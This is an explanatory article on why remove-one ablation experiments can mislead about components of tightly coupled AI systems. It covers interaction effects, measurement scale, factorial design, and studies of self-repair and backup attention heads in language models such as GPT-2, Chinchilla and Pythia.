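# When component-by-component experiments mislead about tightly coupled AI systems

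## What does testing one component at a time assume?

To find out what one part of a complicated system does, researchers often change that part, leave everything else as it was, and measure how the result changes. This is called a single-factor experiment. In artificial intelligence it is usually an ablation, in which the researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with something uninformative, and takes the drop in performance as a measure of the component's importance. Engineers use ablations to decide which parts of a system to keep, and researchers who study the insides of models use them to argue about which parts produce a given behaviour.

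Using a drop in performance to measure how much a part matters assumes that the part would make about the same difference if the other parts were different. This is sometimes true. It is false when parts compensate for one another or when one part works only with another, and then even a carefully run experiment gives a misleading number.

A single component can be tested by removing it from the full system (a remove-one test) or by adding it to a bare system (an add-one test). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends ablations as one of the strongest signs of a credible evaluation. It also warns that a clean ablation on one benchmark does not show that the components are independent.

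### Heads, recipes and scaffolds

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. A stack of layers lies between the input and the output. At each position in the text, the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each component takes the current stream as input and adds its output to the stream.

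Attention heads and MLP neurons do most of the computation. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. For example, a head can copy a name from early in a sentence to the place where the name should come up again. MLP neurons belong to a small network in each layer, called a multilayer perceptron, and work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result.

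To test an attention head, a researcher runs the trained model on a set of prompts, runs it again with the head's output replaced, and compares the logits of the correct answers. The output is replaced because later layers still need an input in its place. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output, and resampling ablation with the head's output on some other prompt. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur in the model's normal operation.

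A training recipe is the set of choices that go into making a model: its architecture, its data, the rule that updates its weights, and the settings of that rule. Testing a change to one of these means training the model twice, with and without the change. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested a gate that scales the output of the attention layers in a small language model. Added to the plain model on its own, the gate cut the prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of error). Across 16 combinations with four other changes, it raised the error by an average of 0.0018 nats, too little to distinguish from chance. Testing the gate alone was therefore a poor guide to its effect when combined with other changes, and Sengupta could not tell which of those changes removes its benefit.

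An agent scaffold, or harness, is everything around a model that lets it carry out a task over many steps, including the prompts, tools, memory and control code. To test the memory module, a researcher might delete it, rerun the same tasks and compare the share the agent completes with and without it. But the boundaries of a module can be hard to draw. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested a coding agent with one switch for a checking tool that the agent could call and another for an automatic check. Both ran the same checking program, so the measured effect of the tool was partly mixed with that of the automatic check.

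### Four measurements for two components

With two components, A and B, there are four possible systems. Write f for the score of each. The interaction between A and B is

I = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

Rearranging the terms makes the meaning plainer:

I = [f(both) − f(B only)] − [f(A only) − f(neither)]

The left bracket is the credit A gets from a remove-one test, and the right bracket is the credit it gets from an add-one test. The interaction is the difference between them. If it is zero, the effects are additive and both tests give A the same credit. The average of the two brackets is A's main effect, which is its effect averaged over the settings of B. For example, *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) applies the formula to two parts of a recommendation system to see whether their combined benefit exceeds the sum of their separate benefits. Some statisticians halve the interaction,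 so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

Now suppose that A and B are substitutes, so that either does most of the job alone.

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 8 |
| A present | 8 | 10 |

Removing A from the full system lowers the score from 10 to 8, so a remove-one test measures A's contribution as 2. Adding A to the bare system raises the score from 0 to 8, so an add-one test measures it as 8. The same is true of B. The interaction is 10 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −6.

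Complements are components that do little apart and a lot together.

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 1 |
| A present | 1 | 10 |

Suppose a system scores 10 with both components, 1 with either alone, and 0 with neither. Each component is then worth 9 points in a remove-one test but only 1 in an add-one test. The interaction is 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +8.

In both tables, the two components together add 10. The remove-one credits sum to 4 for the substitutes and 18 for the complements, while the add-one credits sum to 16 and 2. Remove-one tests therefore undercount substitutes and overcount complements, and add-one tests do the reverse. From the formula, the remove-one credits always sum to the joint gain plus I, and the add-one credits to the joint gain minus I, so both totals are off by the size of I.

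An engineer who tests two substitutes by removing one at a time sees a loss of only 2 points in each test and may delete both, expecting to lose 4 points but losing 10. With complements, testing by adding one component at a time can lead a team to drop two ideas that would have worked together. Many papers instead add components one after another and list the gain at each step. Those gains sum to 10, but each component's share depends on the order, so the first substitute added is credited with 8 points and the second with 2. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which deals with training settings, therefore considers all possible subsets of the changes instead of a single path from default to final settings.

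Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. The main effect of A is 5 in both tables, although the right decision about A is quite different in each. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called testing main effects where interactions exist, without any other information, "an exercise in fatuity".

The remove-one number is still correct. Deleting A today from a system that will keep B has an effect of 2 points, and no other experiment would measure that effect better. But it is a mistake to read the 2 points as a property of A alone.

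Substitutes occur in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. The score was the average logit of the sensible endings minus the average logit of the rest. Removing one early block of neurons, MLP1, lowered the score by 0.374, and removing another, MLP2, lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the interaction is −0.216 by the formula above. With MLP2 gone, removing MLP1 lowered the score by 1.107 − 0.517 = 0.590, well above its remove-one credit of 0.374.

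Exact duplicates are the extreme case of overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has a clone. Remove-one credit collapses because the clone of any missing agent can still do the same work. Partial overlap is easier to miss. In *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing a model to suit a task, a candidate model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone, but their gains shrank when both were used, and remove-one scores obscured the overlap.

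### The choice of scale

Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that one change to a training program doubles its speed and another triples it. From a base of 100 examples per second, the program reaches 200 with the first change, 300 with the second and 600 with both. In examples per second, the interaction is 600 − 200 − 300 + 100 = 200, and the changes look like complements. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a log scale the first change adds log 2 and the second adds log 3, whether or not the other is present, and the interaction is zero.

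The same issue arises constantly in language models, because logits and probabilities are different scales. Suppose a model starts at even odds between two answers, and two components each raise the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the wrong answer's. The probability of the right answer is 50% with neither component, 88% with either one and 98% with both. The effects are additive in logits, but in probabilities the interaction is about −28 percentage points. A remove-one test therefore measures an effect of 10 points for each component, while an add-one test measures 38.

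Whether two effects add thus depends partly on the scale the analyst chooses. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, described the additive law as "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and not implicit in the data. Some rescaling of the scores would make either of the tables above additive, so the existence of such a scale proves little. The question has to determine the scale. For a deployed agent, that scale is usually the share of tasks completed, even if it is awkward to analyze. But if A helps without B and hurts with B, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order will make the two effects add.

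### Fisher's argument

The case against testing one thing at a time comes from agricultural research. In the 1920s the statistician R. A. Fisher worked at Rothamsted, a research station in England where field trials tended to make only a few simple comparisons. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected as "wholly mistaken" the maxim that "we must ask Nature few questions, or, ideally, one question, at a time", because an experimenter often can't answer a question about one factor before settling something about another.

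Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) developed the alternative, the factorial design, which varies several factors together over all their combinations or a balanced selection of them. It also explained interaction in the sense used here, where one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Factorial designs appealed partly because they were economical, since every plot of land is used in every comparison, and partly because their conclusions were more general. Following Fisher, Walker's *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments* (1938) says that a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" when the other conditions varied than when the experimenter held them constant.

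Yates, a colleague of Fisher's at Rothamsted, gave a worked example with peas. The total yield over six plots was 317.3 pounds with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds on its own but only 19.6 with potash. The difference between these two responses, called the interaction, was −28.2 pounds. An experimenter who routinely spread potash on every plot and then tested nitrogen would have judged the response trivial. Yates thought this would be a serious error if the interaction was real, but it was not statistically significant and could have arisen by chance. Unless the pattern recurred in other trials, Yates preferred to use the average response of 33.7 pounds.

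Speed (1990) wrote in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher's view had "clearly won the day" in most of applied science. Machine learning has been slower to adopt it. In *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023) complained that many papers ran no controlled ablations. They proposed varying one factor at a time, noting that the number of runs in a factorial experiment multiplies with each new factor. The same advice now appears in automated research. The system in *NanoResearch* (2026) stores an experiment-design rule that forbids combining several changes in one ablation, on the grounds that this makes attribution impossible. That is true of a combined run on its own, but researchers need the combined run, alongside runs that make each change separately, to see how the changes interact.

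### Two mechanisms behind the same numbers

An interaction is a relation among four scores, and it doesn't show how the system produced them. In the earlier substitute table, the system scores 0 with neither component, 8 with either one alone, and 10 with both. A ceiling could produce these scores if A and B each supply 8 points whatever the other does, but the total cannot exceed 10. Removing one component would not change what the other does, and their effects on the score would depend on one another only because of the ceiling.

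The same table could arise without a ceiling if B responds to the removal of A. Suppose A always supplies 8, while B supplies 2 when A is present and 8 when A is removed. This is compensation, a change in the remaining parts that offsets the loss.

To tell the two apart, the experimenter can remove A while holding B at the output it had in the full system. Under the ceiling, B stays at 8 and the score falls from 10 to 8, while under compensation, B stays at 2 and the score falls from 10 to 2. Researchers call this drop the direct effect of A, which is what A contributes to the output when all other components are held at their original values. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the altered component is free to respond. Under compensation, A has a direct effect of 8 and a total effect of 2, whereas under the ceiling both are 2.

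How the remaining parts respond to a removal depends on the kind of system. Inside a language model, later heads and neurons receive a changed residual stream and compute different outputs. Researchers call this self-repair when it offsets the loss within a single run. If a component is removed before training, the remaining weights develop differently from the start. An agent that has lost its search tool may open files one by one until it finds the right one. It is just as common for parts to depend on each other without responding. For example, two notes in an agent's memory may contain the same password, or a program may pass its tests only if two separate functions are both correct.

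Both mechanisms could contribute to the interaction of −0.216 in GPT-2 small. Removing MLP1 changes what MLP2 computes, because MLP2 comes after it, and the layers that follow also combine the two outputs nonlinearly. The three measured losses are not enough to determine how much of the shortfall comes from each mechanism.

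## What happens when part of a language model is removed?

A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it cannot learn to compensate for a missing part, and any compensation has to be self-repair. Researchers came across self-repair in 2022 while working out how GPT-2 small completes one simple kind of sentence.

### The Mary and John circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and it was positive for 99.3% of them.

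GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads that work together, called a circuit. Some of these heads detect that one name, John, has appeared twice. Others use that information to make later heads attend less to John. Finally, three "name-mover" heads attend to the other name and copy it to the final position, which raises its logit.

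The evidence for the name movers looked strong. To find them, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits. Three heads in the later layers clearly supported the right answer. These heads also copied names well in general. When the researchers tested what each head would write if it attended fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

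The researchers then removed all three name movers at once, expecting the task to fail. They replaced each name mover's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

The researchers repeated their search in the damaged model and found other heads that directly supported the right answer. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy John, the wrong answer.

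Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper about finding such backups. They set the outputs of the three name movers to zero, using samples of 96 prompts, and the margin between the two names fell from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop of about 11% is somewhat larger than the original 5%, though the prompts and the replacement method were different. The backups' combined direct contribution rose in steps from 0.57 to 1.68 as the researchers removed more name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

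Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. So the two groups substitute for each other, and their separate effects add up to only about half of their joint contribution.

A ceiling on the score can also make two parts look like substitutes, so this alone does not show that the backups respond to the loss. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the backups fixed would have made no difference if their outputs had stayed the same after the removal.

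### Direct and total effects in a larger model

One task in one small model is weak evidence for a general phenomenon. GPT-2 small was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this had made the model robust to missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation in a model trained without dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

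Their model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, each cut off just before the answer. One prompt stopped just before naming the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally, which was baseball. They removed either all the attention heads in a layer or its MLP, and replaced the missing output with the output the same part produced on another prompt from the dataset. They did this with 15 alternative outputs and averaged the results.

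For every layer they compared the total effect with the direct effect, both measured on the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect comes from the removal itself. The direct effect does not require a removal at all, because of how the model computes its logits. The final residual stream is the sum of what the components have added to it. To get a token's logit, the model divides the stream by a number σ, which measures the stream's overall size, and multiplies the result by a fixed list of weights w for that token:

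logit = w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / σ

Each cᵢ is the output of one component. As long as σ keeps its original value, the logit is a sum with one term per component. The term w · cᵢ / σ is the direct effect of component i. Zeroing that component while holding everything else fixed would lower the logit by this amount.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the direct effect of removing a layer was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the two effects were only weakly correlated.

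To find out why a removal did less damage than expected, McGrath and colleagues computed the direct effect of every layer before and after it. In one example, they removed the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Several later MLPs that had been pushing the top answer down now did so less strongly. The other attention layers barely changed. This suggests that a removal disturbs only a few later layers, which is fairly good news for anyone who tests components one at a time. But McGrath and colleagues described these examples as largely anecdotal. They also noted that a later layer might be replacing information that does not show up in direct effects on the logits.

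For every layer and every prompt in the full dataset, they then added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the summed changes. This means that the size of the later layers' response was highly predictable from the size of the missing contribution, not that 92% of the damage was repaired.

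Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was removed, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. So a middle layer that directly contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute only about 0.3 in an ablation.

The comparison is less useful at either end of the model. Early layers have almost no direct effect because they work by supplying information to later layers, but their large total effects show that they matter. The last few layers have little after them that could respond to a removal.

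### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, a smaller change than removing a whole layer, by replacing each head's output with output from unrelated text. They measured the results on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset with more varied language than factual prompts. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, up to 7 billion parameters, and used a million tokens for many of the experiments.

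They defined self-repair by a subtraction:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

The logit here is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with something unrelated brings this close to zero, which is a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits. The same head could give quite different results on other tokens:

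| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components work worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

Rushing and Nanda call the top row downstream breakage rather than repair. The measure is a net figure, so zero could also mean that some later components compensated while others broke.

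Most heads contribute noticeably on only a small share of tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed repair. These included heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them, so only the final division by σ could change in response.

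The amount of repair varies widely around the averages. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for a few heads in Pythia-410M, repair for a single head ranged from far less than its direct effect to far more. On some tokens, the model gave the correct answer a higher logit without the head than with it. For one head with a substantial direct effect, the change in the logit when the head was removed had no clear relationship to that effect.

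The researchers had suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that smaller removals would give a cleaner pattern, but the pattern was still noisy. They concluded that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. They also struggled to express average repair as a percentage, since dividing by a small direct effect can give an enormous number. So the regularity at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model should not be used as a correction factor for ablations elsewhere.

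### How to read a small drop

A small drop in performance can mean that a component did little, or that it did a lot and other components made up for its loss. The name movers are the clearest case. A researcher who saw only the 5% drop would probably have left them out of the circuit, although they write the answer in the intact model.

Repair can also make ablation rank components in the wrong order. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 1.0, of which later components restore 70% when A is removed, and head B has a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair. The net effect of removing A is 0.3 and that of removing B is 0.4, so ablation ranks B first.

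The right figure is still 0.3 for an engineer who will delete A and keep everything else. A researcher who wants to know what produces the answer in the intact model learns more from the direct effect, at least for heads near the output. Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired component would be.

Ablation is still quite useful, because repair is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit study mainly has to separate the components that matter from those that don't. A few components typically matter far more than the rest. If a head has 20 times the effect of a typical head, 70% repair would still leave it with 6 times the typical effect, enough to stand out. McGrath and colleagues likewise expected automated searches that rely on ablation to remain somewhat informative.

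This argument is convincing for the most important components but weaker for borderline ones, which may be misclassified if some are repaired more than others. It also fails where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers. Rushing and Nanda warn that this may happen on narrow sets of prompts, which circuit studies often use. Computing direct effects as well is a precaution that takes little extra work, since an ordinary run already supplies the outputs needed. If a late head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, the model is probably compensating for its removal.

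### Larger and newer models

Recent work finds self-repair in newer and somewhat larger models, but the amount varies. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) repeated the Mary and John task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They targeted heads that retrieve the right name. Ten such heads contribute much more in some models than in others, so the researchers adjusted the removal to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits in each model. They then measured how much the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts, and repeated the measurement with the main backup heads held at their original outputs.

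| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Loss measured | Loss with backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative loss means the margin grew. In the three smaller models, the response more than made up for the missing heads, so these heads would have looked useless or slightly harmful in an ablation. In the three larger models, between 54% and 68% of the removed contribution showed up as a loss. The results were similar in a separate comparison at 0.5 logits, where the smallest model recovered completely and the largest still lost about 0.38.

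Larger models still compensated. Holding the backup heads fixed made the outcome worse at every size, by 0.30 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend when, instead of removing the heads, they damaged them by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. In Pythia, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. A test on a small model could therefore make this kind of compression look safer than it would be on a large one.

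Size alone is unlikely to explain how much of the loss a model restores. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% at its middle layers, whereas the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored only about a third. The experiments differed in what they removed, which tasks they used and how the models had been trained. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained model at each size, so their error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

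They also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reported compensation in four instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and in each model a single neuron or a pair of neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. As the researchers weakened that signal, many later components that had been working against the verdict opposed it less, and some came to support it. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as the release of opposition that was already there. Some opposition between components is normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs in five of seven open model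 families.

These experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the most capable models are much larger. If the trend in Pythia and OPT continued, ablations on these larger models would understate a component's direct contribution by less than ablations on smaller ones do. But that trend comes from one task in two families of older models, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

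## Why does the rest of the model compensate?

McGrath and colleagues pointed out that a language model never loses an attention head in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate for a missing one looks like a waste of parameters. Most proposed explanations treat this self-repair as a side effect of something the model does anyway, and several may be right at once.

### Rescaling the residual stream

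The simplest mechanism is the final division by the residual stream's overall size, which involves no other head or neuron. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect for a head in the last layer, where no later component can respond. Write S for the divisor in the intact model and S′ for the divisor after the removal. Then

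change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The first term is the main source of repair. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, measured relative to the average over all tokens, and the head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head shrinks the stream by about 2%, so S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale repairs nearly two fifths of the damage because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

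Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, though it doesn't have to. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components. Removing its output therefore shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. They checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

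Across many layers of several models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. Rushing and Nanda also describe the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

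Rescaling matters less on the Mary and John task. The score there is the difference between two names' logits, so rescaling multiplies only that difference. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the difference is roughly 4.5 logits. Gupta and colleagues removed more and more name-retrieving heads from that model, and rescaling never restored more than 0.21 logits.

### Opposition that relaxes

Late components often lower the logit of the answer that the model is about to give. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right token, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1. The difference of 0.7 logits counts as self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's work.

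McGrath and colleagues use two toy systems to show how canceling a component's output differs from replacing it. In the first, one component adds some amount to the output and a later component subtracts whatever the first one added. In the second, the later component adds nothing while the first one works, and supplies the full amount when it doesn't. Removing the first component has a total effect of zero in both systems, because the output was already zero in the first system and the later component keeps it at its original level in the second.

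Their Chinchilla model compensated in both ways. When they removed early layers, much of the response came from later attention layers. MLPs accounted for more of the response when the removed layer was deeper, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the top answer less than before.

Rushing and Nanda traced this compensation to individual neurons. They removed an attention head just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M and, for each token, looked for the neuron that compensated most. In the intact model, that neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and after the removal it lowered the score less. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that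 compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so disabling one fixed set of neurons would not prevent the compensation.

Attention heads can compensate in the same way. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. In the Mary and John task, these heads attend to Mary because the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream. The researchers replaced the name movers' signal in these heads' input with the signal from a sentence about unrelated people. The heads then attended almost equally to both names, with gaps of 0.08 and 0.0006. So when a researcher removes the name movers, these heads no longer attend more to Mary than to John, and they stop lowering Mary's logit. In another version of GPT-2 small, a head also suppressed the correct name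 less after a removal, but it had attended equally to both names from the start.

When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Suppression heads supplied 0.32 of those logits by suppressing less, and all the other heads and MLPs together supplied 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

The same accounting helps explain why their larger Pythia models repaired less, since a model with little suppression has little to relax. In the 410-million-parameter model, two suppression heads reduced the margin between the names by 1.1 logits, about a quarter of the total. In the 12-billion-parameter model, suppression heads reduced it by only 0.2. When the researchers removed 0.5 logits of support from each model, relaxed suppression restored about 73% of it in the smaller model and little more than 10% in the larger one.

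Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models need suppression to correct an overshoot. In the four smaller models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, whereas in the two largest this preference is strongest at the output. In the four models they followed through training, suppression and overshoot broadly developed together. But they did not intervene during training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

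A related pattern appears on ordinary text. The cancellation between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues reported varies almost linearly with the strength of the earlier layer's output. When they doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially in early layers. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the cancellation was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. The model therefore learns this response during pretraining and uses it whether or not a researcher removes anything.

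### Dropout and iterative inference

The Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers, so self-repair doesn't require them. Dropout may still strengthen it, but to find out, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in dropout.

Evidence from adjacent layers suggests, if anything, that dropout discourages compensation. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and they tentatively link its absence to the dropout used in both. But GPT-2 does have backup heads, so dropout could conceivably discourage one kind of compensation while encouraging another. McGrath and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that if training updates occasionally break a component, training would favour models that can work without it, even when dropout isn't used.

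Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. Several heads may be able to copy the right name, but once an early head has done so, the later ones have little left to correct. If a researcher removes the early head, the error remains until the stream reaches the next head that can fix it.

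Some evidence supports this hypothesis. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups started to copy names. When they added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, its direct effect fell, and adding more output lowered it further. This would make sense if the output also signals that the job is done. But induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, don't seem to be repaired, and neither do heads that attend to the previous token, though this evidence is anecdotal. Some circuits also depend on several distinct steps in order, which is hard to reconcile with many layers being interchangeable. So the hypothesis may describe some heads well but not the whole model.

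### An ablation as a dose

These accounts don't settle whether a backup stays idle until the main component's signal disappears or responds to the strength of that signal all the time. A single removal can't distinguish the two, because it only shows behavior before and after, which fits either explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup responds all the time, and they tested this by changing the signal in steps.

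Each statement in their true/false task had a twin with the same wording except for one fact, so that one of the pair was true and the other false. In each of the four models, the signal came from the core, meaning the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. For each core neuron, let a be its activation on the statement under test, a′ its activation on the twin, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

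dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. When the model reads the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 is a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, which removes the signal and favours neither verdict. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, which reverses the signal and gives the model full support for the wrong verdict.

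At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the twin statement, with the core at the matching dose there, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. Most of these components were single neurons, and the rest were finer parts of a head's or MLP's output, so Ahmad and colleagues call them all directions. Their contributions fell close to a straight line:

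E(dose) = own + gain × dose

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the gain is its fixed response to the core's signal. The fits allow separate "own" values for true and false statements, but the gain is shared. One neuron in Mistral had an own contribution of about −0.39 logits and a gain of −0.40. It therefore lowered the margin by 0.79 in the intact model (dose 1), by 0.39 at dose 0, and by almost nothing at dose −1. A researcher who had only neutralised the core would have seen this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and counted that as repair.

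The researchers tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative gain, which means they oppose the core, and 16 had a positive gain, which means they reinforce it. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 before running the experiment at ½ and −½. The typical prediction for these new doses was off by 9% of the direction's range. The lines explained 65% of the variance in the new measurements in Mistral and between 80% and 91% in the other three models.

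In all four models, directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to have larger gains. This comparison could predict the ranking of the gains but not whether a gain would be positive or negative. The base versions of the models showed the same responses, so instruction training did not create them.

Ahmad and colleagues then tried the method on the Mary and John circuit, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the line, all with negative gains. Five of those seven were backup name movers. The largest gain, −0.89, was seven times the next largest and belonged to one of the heads from *Copy Suppression*. The second suppression head had a curved response, which straightened when the researchers moved the first suppression head together with the core. This suggests that much of the core's influence on the second head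 had been passing through the first.

The core neurons depend on each other too. In models with two core neurons, weakening both could move later directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is that when a researcher changes only one core neuron, the other still carries the signal. Even a carefully graded experiment can therefore mislead if it varies one component at a time.

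### How a dormant backup can have a standing gain

Some backup heads contribute almost nothing in the intact model, which seems hard to reconcile with a response that is always active. The formula shows how both can be true. Take a head with an own contribution of 2 and a gain of −2:

| Dose | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 2 − 2 × 1 | 0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 2 − 2 × 0 | 2 |
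| −1 (reversed) | 2 − 2 × (−1) | 4 |

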